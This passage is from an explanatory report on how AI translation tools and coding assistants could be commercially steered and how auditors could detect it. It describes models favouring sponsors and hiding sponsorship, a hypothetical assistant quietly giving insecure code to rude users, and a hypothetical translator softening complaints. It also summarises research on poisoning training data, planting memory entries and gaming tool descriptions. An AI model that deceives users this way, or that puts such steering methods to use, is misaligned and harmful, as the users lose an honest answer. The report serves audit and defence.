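# Commercially motivated manipulation of output in AI translation tools and coding assistants: how it could be introduced and how to detect it

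## What counts as manipulation, and who could gain from it

Commercially motivated manipulation occurs when the company behind a translation tool or coding assistant uses its control over the output to favour itself or a paying partner, at the user's expense and without the user's knowledge. Many of these tools now run on large language models, programs trained on enormous amounts of text to continue whatever text they receive. The company has a lot of control over what the tool produces, and users rarely see how the company uses it.

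*Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?*, published on Schneier on Security, describes a related problem in web search, where users sometimes cannot tell paid placements from ordinary results on Google's result pages. A language model often gives one answer instead of a list of results to compare, and the user may find that answer hard to judge. Someone who needs a translator usually can't read the translation, and many people who ask for code can't review it.

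### The parties and the product

The *developer* is the company that trains the model, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The *operator* builds a product on the model and sets its instructions. A travel company that puts a translator in its booking app is an operator, and OpenAI is both developer and operator of ChatGPT. The *advertiser* pays to have its goods shown or recommended. The *user* makes the request. (OpenAI's own documents use "developer" for the business customer who builds on its models, which is the operator here.)

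The operator puts a *system prompt*, a set of instructions that the user normally never sees, in front of the user's message, and the product may add search results or stored documents. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public statement of how its models should behave, ranks OpenAI's own rules first, then the operator's instructions, then the user's, and gives text from web pages and tools no authority by default. It acknowledges that users may not know about the operator's instructions and that users and operators may want different things. OpenAI may also insert messages that the operator never sees, so an auditor who obtains the operator's system prompt may still not have all the instructions the model received.

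*Steering* is any measure that moves the output towards a goal other than the user's request. Much of it is harmless. One of OpenAI's examples is a maths tutor whose operator tells it to give hints and withhold the solution, even when the pupil asks for it. Steering can apply all the time or only in response to a *trigger*, which is a word, topic or user trait that changes the output. It can also favour a *sponsored option*, a product or service whose seller pays the operator when the assistant recommends it or the user buys it.

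### A three-part test

Steering counts as manipulation here when the output departs from what the user asked for, someone else gains from the departure, and nobody tells the user.

The first part needs a baseline. Wu and Bao (2025), in *Advertising in AI systems*, offer one in the form of a design rule for assistants that carry sponsored content. Write *U* for the usefulness of an answer to the request *x*. Their rule is

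*U*(answer with ads) ≥ α · *U*(answer without ads), with α above 0 and at most 1.

At α = 1, the sponsor's influence doesn't make the answer any less useful to the user. At α = 0.9, the platform accepts answers that are a tenth less useful to the user in order to benefit the sponsor. Usefulness is hard to measure, but the right comparison is between answers to the same request with and without the commercial interest. An awkward case remains even at α = 1. Suppose two hotels suit a traveller equally well and the assistant picks the one that pays. The traveller gets an equally good hotel, but someone who asks for a recommendation is normally asking for a choice on the merits, so an undisclosed payment that breaks the tie still departs from the request.

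The gain can be a commission, a continued partnership or a smaller computing bill, and it need not be planned. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) defines "LLM dark patterns" as manipulative or deceptive strategies, intended or emergent, that steer users towards beliefs, decisions or behaviours they might not otherwise adopt. The definition does not require intent because an outsider often cannot tell whether a company designed a behaviour or whether it came out of opaque training. The three-part test also leaves motive for later, but it requires a beneficiary, whom an investigator can look for in contracts and partner lists. It will therefore sometimes count an accident as manipulation, such as when a model over-recommends its developer's software only because the training text was full of it. A positive result identifies a harm and a beneficiary, but assigning blame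 takes further work, and the law has its own definitions.

Users have to see the disclosure where the output is affected. A sentence about "partner-optimised communications" deep in the terms of service would not make a guest aware that the app had rewritten her complaint.

### Two invented cases

Neither of the following cases is real, and a search for documented instances turned up none.

A hypothetical travel company earns commission on hotel bookings, and its app translates messages between guests and hotels. A guest writes in Korean that her room was filthy and that the night manager laughed when she asked to move. The app translates this faithfully into English unless the hotel is a partner, in which case it writes that the room was not quite as clean as she had hoped and that the manager was unable to arrange a move. The trigger is the partner hotel's name. The hotel keeps its good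 record, the travel company may avoid a refund, and the guest doesn't notice the change because she reads no English. The case meets all three parts of the test. It would fail the first if she had asked for a diplomatic version. If the app softened every complaint about every hotel, it would still translate poorly, but partner hotels would have no special advantage and the evidence of a commercial motive would be much weaker.

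In the second case, two users ask a coding assistant for a login page. The polite one gets code that keeps what visitors type separate from the database commands. The other, who has just called the assistant garbage and its maker a fraud, gets code that pastes the visitor's text straight into a command, so an attacker can type a command of their own and read or wipe the database (programmers call this flaw SQL injection). Both versions run and let people log in. Nobody who asks for a login page wants the insecure version, and the assistant gives no warning.

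Who gains is less obvious. A company might save money by using a cheaper model for customers it expects to leave, or it might want its critics' projects to fail. Without a benefit like these, the behaviour is a dangerous defect that harms users just as much, but it isn't commercial manipulation. An investigator who has measured the gap in quality still has to establish who benefits from it.

### Four things that resemble it

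Wu and Bao distinguish static advertisements, which are the same for every viewer and separate from the platform's main content, from generative ones, where sponsored material is added to the information the model uses to write its answer. Their example of a generative advertisement is a new shoe company that pays to be included in the discussion when a user asks for the best running shoes under $100. A labelled static advertisement beneath an answer is not manipulation, because it doesn't change the answer and the user can see that it is an advertisement. Other formats are harder to classify. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of Sponsored Agents, which let a user who has clicked an advertisement in ChatGPT start a conversation with an agent that a business sponsors. The user knows whose agent it is when they click, but may not still have that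 in mind twenty messages later.

An open refusal departs from the user's request and may well serve the operator, but the user knows about it and can go elsewhere. OpenAI gives the example of an assistant for a shop called Acme that is told not to mention other stores and to steer the conversation back to Acme's products. When a customer asks to buy a competitor's product, the approved reply begins with "No" and offers similar Acme products. Customers expect a shop's assistant to sell the shop's goods, but the same silence about competitors would be much harder to defend in a tool that presented itself as a neutral comparison service.

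Ending an abusive conversation is a more drastic kind of refusal. In August 2025 Anthropic gave some of its Claude models the ability to close a chat after persistent abuse. The user can see that the chat is over and can start another. In the hypothetical coding case, the conversation appears to continue normally, and the user leaves with code that looks finished.

The last of the four, ordinary error, is the hardest to rule out. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Yi and Chen, 2025) catalogues the ways language models go wrong, and two of its entries bear on the invented cases. Models sometimes answer a text when the user asked for a translation of it. They also sometimes give worse answers to prompts with poor grammar, typos or informal structure, which the paper lists as "sandbagging". Angry people tend to make more typos, so a furious message could draw weaker code because of its misspellings and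 not because of the insult. A single bad translation is therefore not enough to show manipulation. The errors would have to follow the trigger and repeatedly favour the beneficiary.

### The money

Advertising in AI assistants grew from an experiment to a large business within 2026. On 9 February, OpenAI started testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States for adults on the free plan and on Go, the cheapest paid plan. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the company chooses advertisements based on the topic of the conversation and the user's past chats and interactions with advertisements. OpenAI reported on 31 August that the business had reached an annualised revenue rate of $1 billion in under 200 days (*A milestone in expanding access to AI*, 2026). That is still less than a dollar a year for each of its more than one billion weekly users.

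Growth has not slowed since. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reports 20,000 advertisers in late August. By OpenAI's own count in *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, more than 100,000 had run campaigns by 21 October, when the service covered 89 countries. OpenAI's *Ad policies*, updated on 20 November, permit ads for travel and digital products, so sellers in the industries of both invented cases can already buy space beside an answer.

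Rivals introduced advertisements earlier. According to the essay at Schneier on Security, Perplexity began experimenting with them in 2024, Microsoft's Copilot followed a few months later, and by January 2026 Google's AI Mode and Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus carried them too. These are search, shopping and general-purpose assistants, not dedicated translators or coding tools. But a company can gain from manipulation without selling advertisements. The travel company in the first case, for example, already earns its money from hotels. For coding, Wu and Bao describe a hypothetical assistant that connects software vendors with engineers, and whose operator tells it to use commercial software instead of open-source alternatives.

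None of this is evidence that money has changed an answer. The closest thing to an allegation came in December 2025, when reports circulated that OpenAI's models could prioritize sponsored content in ChatGPT's responses. PPC Land's *OpenAI finally pulls trigger on ChatGPT ads after monthslong delay* describes these reports and the denial that Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, posted in January. The reports were about what the models could do and did not establish that users had received such responses.

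Critics mostly base their arguments on commercial incentives. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, asks how users could trust a model to put accuracy before profit if its training rewarded advertising revenue. Zoë Hitzig, a former OpenAI researcher whose warning Communicate reported, expects commercial pressure to weaken early safeguards and points to Facebook's history. OpenAI replies that its subscription and enterprise businesses are strong and that it ranks user trust above revenue. Both sides are making predictions about an advertising business that is less than a year old.

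### What developers promise

OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), published before the first advertisement ran, sets out five advertising principles. The one most relevant to manipulation is "answer independence": "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you." OpenAI also requires advertisements to be clearly labelled and separate from the answer, and its advertising policies forbid them to imitate ChatGPT's voice or appearance in a way that could mislead users. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) reports that one system writes the reply while another searches for matching advertisements, using its own language model to interpret the chat and nominate candidates. Users can check that an advertisement is labelled and set apart from the answer, but they cannot check from outside that the answer is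 independent. Using a separate system to choose advertisements also does not show how OpenAI trained the model that writes the replies.

The Model Spec also contains a broader rule, under the heading "No other objectives", which forbids OpenAI's models to pursue revenue or upselling for OpenAI or any other language-model provider as a goal in itself. Its example is a user on the free plan who is short of money and wonders about upgrading; a reply that pushes the paid plan violates the rule. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) restates OpenAI's commitment to optimise responses for the user's benefit and its promise never to intentionally compromise objectivity through system messages in ChatGPT. OpenAI revised the Spec in August 2026, and the changes listed in its *Model Release Notes* do not mention advertising.

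These promises are strongest for OpenAI's own products. OpenAI encourages other companies that build on its models to follow its transparency commitments but does not require it, and it treats truthfulness and objectivity as defaults that an explicit instruction can override. In every deployment, it draws a red line against using its models for "targeted or scaled exclusion, manipulation". An instruction to soften complaints about partner hotels ought to count as a violation, though the wording leaves room for argument.

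OpenAI gives operators such latitude on the grounds that those who impose overly restrictive rules on users will lose out in an open market. That is plausible for restrictions people can notice, but the Korean guest can't switch to a competitor over a mistranslation she will never read.

Anthropic addresses operators more directly in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. Operators may restrict and adjust what Claude does for users, but they may not turn it against those users' basic interests. Whatever the operator's instructions, Claude should tell users what it can't help with, even if it doesn't explain why. It also may not deliver a deliberately watered-down result while pretending otherwise, which describes the coding case almost exactly.

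Documents like this set targets for training. OpenAI admits that its production models do not yet fully follow the Spec, because training can lag behind a revision and can accidentally teach conflicting behaviour. If ChatGPT did push the paid plan on that hard-up user, it would be breaking a published rule, but the cause could be a training fault that nobody at the company wanted.

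## Where in a product the output can be steered

Commercial steering can enter a translation tool or coding assistant at several points, which different people control. When a Korean guest complains to a hotel through a travel company's translation app, the app chooses a model and puts the company's instructions in front of her message. It may also add a glossary of hotel terms or stored notes about her. The model, which its developer trained months earlier, then writes the English version, and the app can edit that version before sending it to the hotel. A coding assistant works in much the same way, but it also reads the user's files and can call outside tools, and steering can enter through these too.

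| Entry point | Who can use it | Cost | Trace | What an outsider can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data and fine-tuning | The developer, an operator that fine-tunes, anyone whose text ends up in the training data | Hundreds to thousands of examples, plus computing time | Training files and records of training runs | Only the outputs, unless the developer publishes the model |
| System prompt | The operator and the developer | One sentence | The stored prompt and its earlier versions | Nothing directly |
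| Retrieved documents and tool descriptions | The operator, website owners, tool vendors | One edited sentence or description | The document itself, retrieval logs | The sources, if the product cites them |
| Stored memory | The operator, the user, websites whose links the user clicks | One link | The saved entry and the link | The account holder can usually read the entry |
| Routing | The operator or the developer | Often negative, because it saves money | Routing logs and invoices | Speed, style and sometimes a model name |
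| Text added after generation | The operator | A few lines of ordinary code | The product's source code | The finished text, with no mark where the addition begins |

### Training data and fine-tuning

Much of a language model's training text comes from the public web. Developers then *fine-tune* the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want, and operators can often do this too. A company that wanted a model to favour its products could add examples of the model doing so at this stage. An outsider has to get such examples into the training data without the company noticing, which researchers call *data poisoning*. Most of the experiments concern outsiders, but they also suggest roughly how few examples a company would need.

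Translation systems were an early target. In *Putting words into the system's mouth*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) attacked German-to-English systems trained partly on English text of the kind developers collect from the web. They planted English sentences that paired a chosen word with a chosen name or thing, and the trained system then added that word when translating harmless German sentences. With 1,024 planted sentences in a small training set, its translations called Van Gogh a madman more than 90% of the time and cigarettes wholesome a little over half the time. Poisoning 0.02% of the training set could be enough for the attack to work. The cigarette test resembles the hypothetical travel app because it slants what a text says about one thing and aims to leave all other translations unchanged.

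*A Targeted Attack on Black-Box Neural Machine Translation with Parallel Data Poisoning* (2020) reports that the attack succeeded with only 32 planted examples among 200,000, but failed when someone poisoned the first stage of training and the developer then fine-tuned on clean data. Both papers tested dedicated translation systems, not general language models.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that training on more clean text hardly made models harder to poison. They trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). At every size, 250 planted documents were enough and 100 were too few, although those 250 made up just 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered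 more than their share. But the planted behaviours were crude, with the model producing gibberish or switching from English to German after a trigger phrase. Further training on clean text slowly wore the language switch away. The study doesn't show whether 250 documents could teach a model a subtle preference for one brand.

Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues (2026), in *Thought-Transfer*, tested something much closer to advertising. Developers download public collections of worked reasoning to make their models better at hard problems. The experimenters altered the reasoning in about 1% of the examples and kept the questions and correct final answers. One test altered only chemistry examples to try to make the trained model recommend a particular privacy service when people asked about online privacy. Another tried to get the model to write code that loaded an unverified software library.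 Success rates passed 70%, on models of up to 14 billion parameters. The trained models also scored 10 to 15% better on standard benchmarks, which would give a team good reason to keep the data. Filters that look for unnatural text missed the changes. Automated raters caught them only by also discarding a lot of clean data.

It is harder to investigate why a coding assistant keeps recommending one vendor's product when the bias could have more than one source. The vendor may have paid for the recommendations, or somebody may have slipped the bias into a public dataset without the developer's knowledge.

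For translation tools, it also matters whether poisoning in one language spreads to others. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports conflicting results. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, poisoned examples in one or two languages affected more than ten others, with success rates generally above 90%. Separate tests with English and Chinese found hardly any transfer. Until someone explains the difference, an auditor who has found a tool's German output clean should still test its Korean output.

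An outsider can't see the training files and has to judge the model by its behaviour. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how hard that is in *AuditBench*. They trained copies of a public model, Llama 3.3 70B, to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, including self-promotion, and then trained the copies not to admit it. One of their two methods needed 6,000 example conversations, half of which showed the behaviour, and that is a small job for any company that already fine-tunes models.

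An AI investigator then examined each copy and could make ten guesses. With ordinary chat and control of the system prompt, it identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which used a second model to produce many varied prompts, raised this to 58%. Tools that read the model's internal activity did worse than the best prompting tools, so lacking access to the weights handicaps an auditor less than one might expect. Self-promotion was among the easier behaviours to find because it appeared in ordinary answers. A preference that appears only when a message names a partner hotel would be much easier to miss. But an auditor who suspects the travel company knows which names to try, whereas the AI investigator knew only that someone had planted a behaviour.

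### The system prompt

An operator can also write the preference into the system prompt. This takes one sentence, and the operator can change it overnight or use it for only some customers. The prompt is stored as text in the company's files, so a regulator who can demand documents should ask for old versions as well as the current one. Users can do little to check for such an instruction. They can ask the assistant what its instructions are, but an operator can tell it not to answer, and a denial doesn't show that the instruction is absent.

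There is at least one report of this. *Unknown Unknowns* (Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr, 2026) cites a 2023 article about mental-health support applications whose prompts instructed them to promote drug sales, without informing users that this was advertising.

The instruction doesn't have to be strict. In *Ads in AI Chatbots*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 23 models from seven families act as a travel assistant on a flight-booking website. The system prompt named three sponsoring airlines, drawn at random for each trial, and asked the model to favour them. One version read "Please prioritize displaying flights from the following sponsoring airlines". Two other wordings, one about guiding customers and one citing company guidelines, made no significant difference to the results.

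In the basic test, a customer wants to fly from New York to Mumbai, and the model has to suggest one of two flights. The sponsor's ticket costs between $1,200 and $1,500, and the other airline's between $500 and $699. (Wu and colleagues call the sponsored flight nearly twice as expensive, but at these prices it would usually be more than twice as expensive.) Each request includes a few details from which the model could guess how well off the customer is. The researchers ran 100 trials for every combination of model, customer type and reasoning setting (whether the model worked through the problem before answering).

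The flight choice is one of seven conflicts of interest in the study. Wu and colleagues derived them from the philosopher Paul Grice's rules for cooperative conversation (be truthful, informative, relevant and clear) and from American advertising law. They tested all 23 models on the first conflict and somewhat fewer on the others.

| Conflict | What would favour the company | What the models did |
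|---|---|---|
| Two equal products, of which the sponsored one costs more | Recommending the sponsored one | 18 of 23 models did so more than half the time |
| The user asks to buy from a vendor that isn't a sponsor | Bringing up the sponsor's alternative | Every model did so at least some of the time, Grok 4.1 Fast every time |
| The user will choose between a sponsored product and another | Lying, or praising the sponsored one | No false statements found; Grok 4.1 Fast described the sponsored flight more favourably about 95% of the time |
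| Sponsorship might put the user off | Keeping quiet about it | Models left it out 65% of the time on average |
| The sponsored product has a flaw, here its price | Hiding the flaw | Models left out the price 21% of the time on average, mostly weaker models |
| The model can do a task that a sponsor also sells | Sending the user to the sponsor | All ten models solved the maths problem, and seven sometimes advertised a study service as well |
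| The sponsor's service is likely to harm the user | Recommending it anyway | Nine of ten models recommended payday lenders at least 60% of the time |

Grok 4.1 Fast recommended the expensive flight in 83% of trials, Qwen 3 Next in 70%, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. In the last test, where people short of money for rent or insulin asked for advice, Claude 4.5 Opus suggested the lenders in at most 1% of its answers. A model can therefore decline to follow such an instruction, but an operator who wanted a compliant model could choose from several others.

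Customers who seemed wealthy got the sponsored recommendation 64.1% of the time, against 48.6% for those who seemed poor. The gap was 62 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1 and 57 for Gemini 3 Pro, while Claude 4.5 Opus showed almost none. Reasoning widened the gap, raising the rate for wealthy customers by 17.5 points on average and possibly lowering it a little for poor ones. Some of the gap may not be due to wealth, because the wealthy customers were surgeons and executives on their way to a concert or a holiday, while the poorer ones had a family emergency or trouble at work. A model might be less likely to recommend an expensive ticket to someone in distress, whatever they earn.

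A follow-up test stated the customer's funds and the commission outright. Wu and colleagues then fitted this formula to each model's choices:

log-odds of recommending the sponsor = α + β · (*c*ₙ − *c*ₛ)/*w* + γ · *r* · *c*ₛ

Here *c*ₛ and *c*ₙ are the prices of the sponsored and the other flight, *w* is the customer's wealth, *r* is the commission rate, and α is the model's general inclination to recommend the sponsor. A high β means that the model recommends the sponsored flight less often when the extra cost is large for this customer, and a high γ means that it does so more often when the company earns more. Most models responded to the customer's wealth. Their response to the commission, which was 1, 10 or 20%, was weaker and less consistent, perhaps because some were already recommending the sponsor almost every time. This makes detection a little harder, because an auditor can't rely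 on comparing recommendations with commissions. An instruction can work without the two rising together.

When the customer could afford only the cheaper ticket, the models suggested the expensive one 21.4% of the time on average.

The researchers also tried adding a sentence that told the model to act only in the customer's interest. Most models shifted towards the customer, though often not all the way. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini mostly shifted the other way and often recommended the sponsor more than 90% of the time. Such an instruction in a system prompt is therefore poor evidence that the product treats customers well, and an auditor who obtains the prompt still has to test the output.

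Disclosure was poor almost everywhere. In this part of the study, the customer asked to book a particular flight with an airline that wasn't a sponsor. When GPT-5.1 brought up a sponsored flight, it failed to mention the sponsorship in 81 to 99% of cases, depending on the setting. For Claude 4.5 Opus, which did well on most of the other tests, the figure was 95 to 100%. How often Claude brought up the sponsored flight is unclear, because the paper's text gives 28% for poorer customers and 50% for wealthier ones, while the full results give 56 to 90%. The instructions didn't tell the models to hide or reveal the sponsorship. So if an assistant doesn't mention a commercial tie, its operator may have ordered that or may never have thought about disclosure.

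All of these models were instructed to favour sponsors. The study shows how easily an operator could get this behaviour, but it is not evidence that any company has given such an instruction. GPT-4o judged framing and concealment, so those rates depend on its accuracy. The newest models in the study came out in late 2025, and their successors may behave differently. The study also didn't test translation or coding. Softening a complaint in translation means misreporting what somebody wrote. The models might refuse to do that more often than they refused to give a sales pitch, since they told no outright lies about the flights.

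### Retrieved documents and tools

When an assistant searches the web or a company database, the operator decides what the search covers and how to rank the results. The operator can therefore favour a partner without changing the model or the prompt. Translation products may also use a glossary, which is a list of terms with fixed translations. A slanted entry would affect every text that contained the term.

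People outside the company can also steer the output by changing text that the product retrieves. In *Characterizing Adversarial GEO via Implicit Brand Injection*, Kriplani and Wang (2026) rewrote one sentence in each of 1,000 informational web articles to mention an invented brand. The sentence didn't recommend the brand or contain any instructions for the model. When a search-and-answer system built on these articles answered questions that named no brand, up to 62.7% of its answers mentioned the invented one. This required no access to the model and no knowledge of what people would ask.

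That figure comes from the most favourable condition, in which the brand fitted the article's subject and the question closely matched the article. The system also searched only 1,000 articles, whereas a real page would compete with the whole web. Still, the altered sentence is very hard to object to, because a reader would see an ordinary article that happens to name a product.

Coding agents have a similar weakness in how they choose tools. An agent picks which outside services to call, such as a database or a testing service, by reading short descriptions that the vendors write. Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, edited some of these descriptions without changing the tools. GPT-4.1 and a small Qwen model then used the tools with the edited descriptions more than ten times as often as the same tools with the original ones.

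Vendors may even gain more from a well-written description than from paying openly. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) reviews experiments in which AI shopping agents penalized products labeled "sponsored", and others in which the treatment of sponsored listings depended on whom the agent was serving, according to its system prompt. If a label reduces sales and a well-written description increases them, an honest advertiser is at a disadvantage.

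Bias introduced through search results or tool descriptions is easier to trace than bias from training or prompts, because the text that caused it exists outside the model. If the product cites its sources, an outsider can read them, save copies and look for older versions. Tool descriptions are often public too. However, an outsider can't see which pages the search found but ranked too low for the model to use.

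### Stored memory

Assistants increasingly keep notes about a user between conversations, such as the user's preferred tone or current project. Anyone who can write to those notes can influence later answers.

Companies are already trying to steer AI assistants through their memory. Microsoft (2026) spent 60 days reviewing links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, that were meant to plant a recommendation in an assistant's memory. The prompts were hidden behind helpful-looking buttons, which typically offered to summarise a page with AI. Clicking a button opened the user's own assistant with a request already filled in. The request asked for a summary and told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. The most aggressive examples also asked it to store several lines of marketing copy. All the senders were real businesses, from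 more than a dozen industries including health and finance, and one sold security products. Free software makes such buttons easy to add to a website.

Microsoft counted attempts, not successes. The effect varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases Microsoft could no longer reproduce behaviour people had reported earlier. Microsoft also sells its own assistant, and the report describes that assistant's protections at some length. But the prompts are solid evidence of intent, since they state what the sender wanted.

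An ordinary person can find traces of a planted memory in the full link, which shows the request, and on the settings page where most assistants list what they have stored. Microsoft advises users to delete entries they don't recognise, but anyone building a case should copy them first to preserve the evidence.

A note planted in the assistant's memory changes the answers in one account only, so an auditor who opens a new account will probably see nothing wrong, even though the user's complaint is correct. A user may also blame the assistant's maker for a bias that came from a button on somebody's blog.

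### Routing to another model

Large models cost more to run than small ones, so many products send simple requests to a cheap model, or keep the best one for people who pay more. Software called a *router* makes this choice. It can use any information available about a request, including its length, its language and the customer's plan. In principle it could also use the tone of the message or the name of a hotel. In the hypothetical coding case, the router could give angry customers worse code by sending their requests to a weaker model. No part of the system would contain an instruction to write bad code, and the weaker model would be working normally.

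Routing can also switch on a hidden agenda. Srivastav and colleagues combined routing with role descriptions to produce ten kinds of hidden agenda, including commercial promotion and unsafe coding, in two small public models. The agenda appeared only in answers on a chosen topic, and people who checked a sample confirmed that the method worked reliably. The researchers put the steering in the software around the models and left the models unchanged, so an expert who examined only the model files would not have found it.

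A switch to another model may be noticeable from outside as faster replies, shorter answers or a change of style. Some products name the model they use, but the operator's software supplies that name and could give a false one. A difference between two users can also have a harmless cause, such as one of them paying for a better plan or the service being busy that evening. The operator's logs are better evidence. If the operator rents its models from a developer, the developer's invoices should also show how much the operator used each model, so a regulator has a second company to ask. Routing can also affect the price a customer pays without changing the answer, as with Claude Code's billing rule.

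### Text added after generation

Ordinary software can change a model's output after the model has written it. The operator can add a promotional line, replace a link with one that earns a commission, or swap certain words for milder ones. This is the easiest kind of steering to build, and it works with any model, even one carefully trained to be honest. GitHub Copilot's tips are an example from coding.

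The user gets one finished text and can't tell which words came from the model. But a simple list of substitutions turns "filthy" into "not quite clean" every time, while a model asked to translate ten complaints will phrase them in ten slightly different ways. If the same phrase keeps appearing in unrelated translations, and only when they concern partner hotels, a fixed rule is a likely explanation. An operator could avoid the repetition by having a second model do the rewriting, but that would require another model call for every message.

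With a coding agent, the added text may end up in the user's own project. Programmers usually keep a version history, which records each change to their files and when it happened. A promotional comment or an unrequested software package would then stay on record, under the user's control, even after the company removed the code that inserted it.

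## How to test a translation tool for slanted output

A translation is hard to check because the people who rely on it can usually read only one of the two texts. When a Korean hotel guest complains through a translation app, she can't read the English version, and the manager can't read the Korean. If the app softens her complaint and the manager replies with a mild apology, she will probably blame the hotel and not the app.

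*Toward Machine Interpreting* (2025) describes a professional norm for human interpreters, who should keep their own agendas and opinions out of the speech and earn trust through accuracy and by admitting doubts and mistakes. Translation software rarely indicates when its output is uncertain, yet people use that output to make decisions about others. According to a leaked document described in *Linguistic Inequity in Facebook Content Moderation*, Facebook machine-translates posts so that English-speaking reviewers can decide whether to remove them. The study found a significant difference between two groups' views on which posts were permissible, and treats this as a warning about automated translation.

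### Pairs that differ only in the company's name

Most sentences have many acceptable translations, so an auditor can't mark the output against a single correct answer. Metamorphic testing avoids this problem by changing the input in a known way and checking whether the output changes as it should. Sun and Zhou (2018) used it to test Google Translate and Microsoft Translator in *Metamorphic testing for machine translations*. Tests for bias apply the same idea. According to the survey *Fairness Testing* (2022), the translations of a sentence and its altered copy should match, apart from the altered word. *SemMT* (2020) describes an early test that swapped people's names before "likes" or "hates" and brand names after. That test was meant to find errors, but a test for commercial slant can use the same design.

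For the hypothetical travel app, the auditor writes a complaint in Korean about a partner hotel and makes a copy that names a rival instead. The rest of the text should be identical, including the typos, except where the new name requires a different particle, because certain Korean particles change with the last sound of the word before them. The complaints should cover different matters, such as dirt, noise, billing and rude staff, because trying fifty hotel names in one template is closer to running one test than fifty.

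Names can also affect a translation for reasons unrelated to money. Sharkey (2025), in *Translation and Ideology in the Age of AI*, used DeepL to translate a German story about a daughter called Monika, then changed her to a son called Max. Every "father" and "mother" in the English became "dad" and "mum". Sharkey guessed that the informal sound of "Max" was responsible and tried "Theodore" instead, which restored "father" and "mother". A hotel's name might likewise change the tone of a translated complaint about it. The auditor should therefore test several partners and several rivals of similar price and style, and perhaps an invented hotel as well. The cleanest comparison is between translations about the same hotel before and after it joins or leaves the partner programme during the test, since its name stays the same.

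The auditor has to submit the complaints through the real app, because the steering may be in the operator's software rather than in the model. The auditor also needs to see what the hotel receives, which requires a cooperative hotel or an account on the receiving side. A language model's wording varies from one run to the next, so the auditor should submit each complaint several times, in mixed order and on different days.

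The auditor then runs the same pairs through other translators with no known tie to the travel company. If those also soften complaints about that company, the cause is probably something about the names. When the auditor knows which model the app runs on, one of the controls should be that model with a plain instruction to translate.

### Scoring the translations

Two or more bilingual judges compare each translation with its source. They shouldn't know what the auditor suspects, and the auditor should first replace the hotel's name with a neutral label in both texts. The judges' task is more definite if they have a list of facts to check. For the guest's complaint, the facts would be that the room was filthy, that she asked to move and that the night manager laughed. The judges mark each fact as kept, weakened or missing, and rate the tone separately.

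Testers should ignore changes that affect only wording, because these are common in machine output. *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation* (2026) compared human editors with language models that revised human draft translations. The humans changed 52% of the segments, and the models changed 87% to 99%. An app that has a second model polish its translations will therefore change almost every sentence, even if no sponsor is involved.

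Standard quality scores are a poor substitute for the judges. *Ready to Translate, Not to Represent?* (2025) found many translations that were grammatical and faithful in meaning but still showed strong cultural or social bias. *Towards Style Alignment in Cross-Cultural Translation* (2025) found that how well translations preserved style, such as politeness, had little positive relation to two common quality scores, and for some models the relation was negative. A slanted translation, such as one in which the manager "was unable to arrange a move", could therefore score well.

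The second of these papers also found that language models pull translations towards a neutral tone. Some texts by native speakers are very polite or very rude, but translations rarely are. A furious complaint will therefore often come out calmer whichever hotel it concerns, so the auditor has to check whether complaints about partner hotels are softened more than complaints about others.

Ordinary errors are common as well. *Testing Machine Translation via Referential Transparency* started from 200 sentences and found 123 faulty translations by Google Translate and 142 by Bing, including omissions and wrong words. About a fifth of the problems it reported were false alarms. TidBITS's *Google Translate Forks Up* (2025) describes a stranger error, in which a browser's automatic translation turned "yes" into "forks" in a Pew Research Center survey. A less absurd error that happened to favour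 a hotel could easily look deliberate to someone who had seen only that one.

The judges also need to agree with each other more than luck would produce. Suppose each of them marks 12% of translations as softened. Two judges who did so at random would still agree 79% of the time (0.12² + 0.88²), mostly on translations that both called faithful. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

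If the judges agree on 95% of translations, κ is (0.95 − 0.79)/0.21, or about 0.76, which is fairly good. At 80% agreement, κ would be close to zero.

A language model can do the judging much faster, but it adds errors. The automated judge in *Ready to Translate, Not to Represent?* often used the label "sociocultural" when it couldn't detect a bias. A model may also miss the same problems as the translator it is judging. The model is useful for picking out suspicious pairs from thousands, but people should then score a fixed sample that includes pairs the model passed as clean.

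### What back-translation misses

A tester without a bilingual judge can translate the output back into the original language and compare it with the source. This can expose a missing sentence, but it is much less reliable for detecting changes in tone. *Hijacking Text Heritage* (2026) notes that each translation in a round trip can add its own distortions. If a Korean text is translated into English and comes back milder, either translation could have softened it. The translation back into Korean can also hide a change, for instance by rendering a vague English phrase with a stronger Korean one.

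Back-translating with the same tool is worse, because the hotel's name is still in the text and may trigger the same steering again. The guest also has no English text to back-translate, because the app sends it straight to the hotel.

Back-translation works better on pairs of texts. If the auditor uses one independent translator to translate the partner's and the rival's English versions back into the original language, this step will add roughly the same distortion to both. A consistent difference between the results is then a good reason to hire bilingual judges.

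### A worked example

In a hypothetical test, an auditor sends 200 pairs of complaints through the travel app five times each and counts a complaint as softened if the judges find a weakened or missing fact in at least three of its five translations.

| | Rival's complaint softened | Rival's complaint faithful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's complaint softened | 6 | 30 | 36 |
| Partner's complaint faithful | 6 | 158 | 164 |
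| Total | 12 | 188 | 200 |

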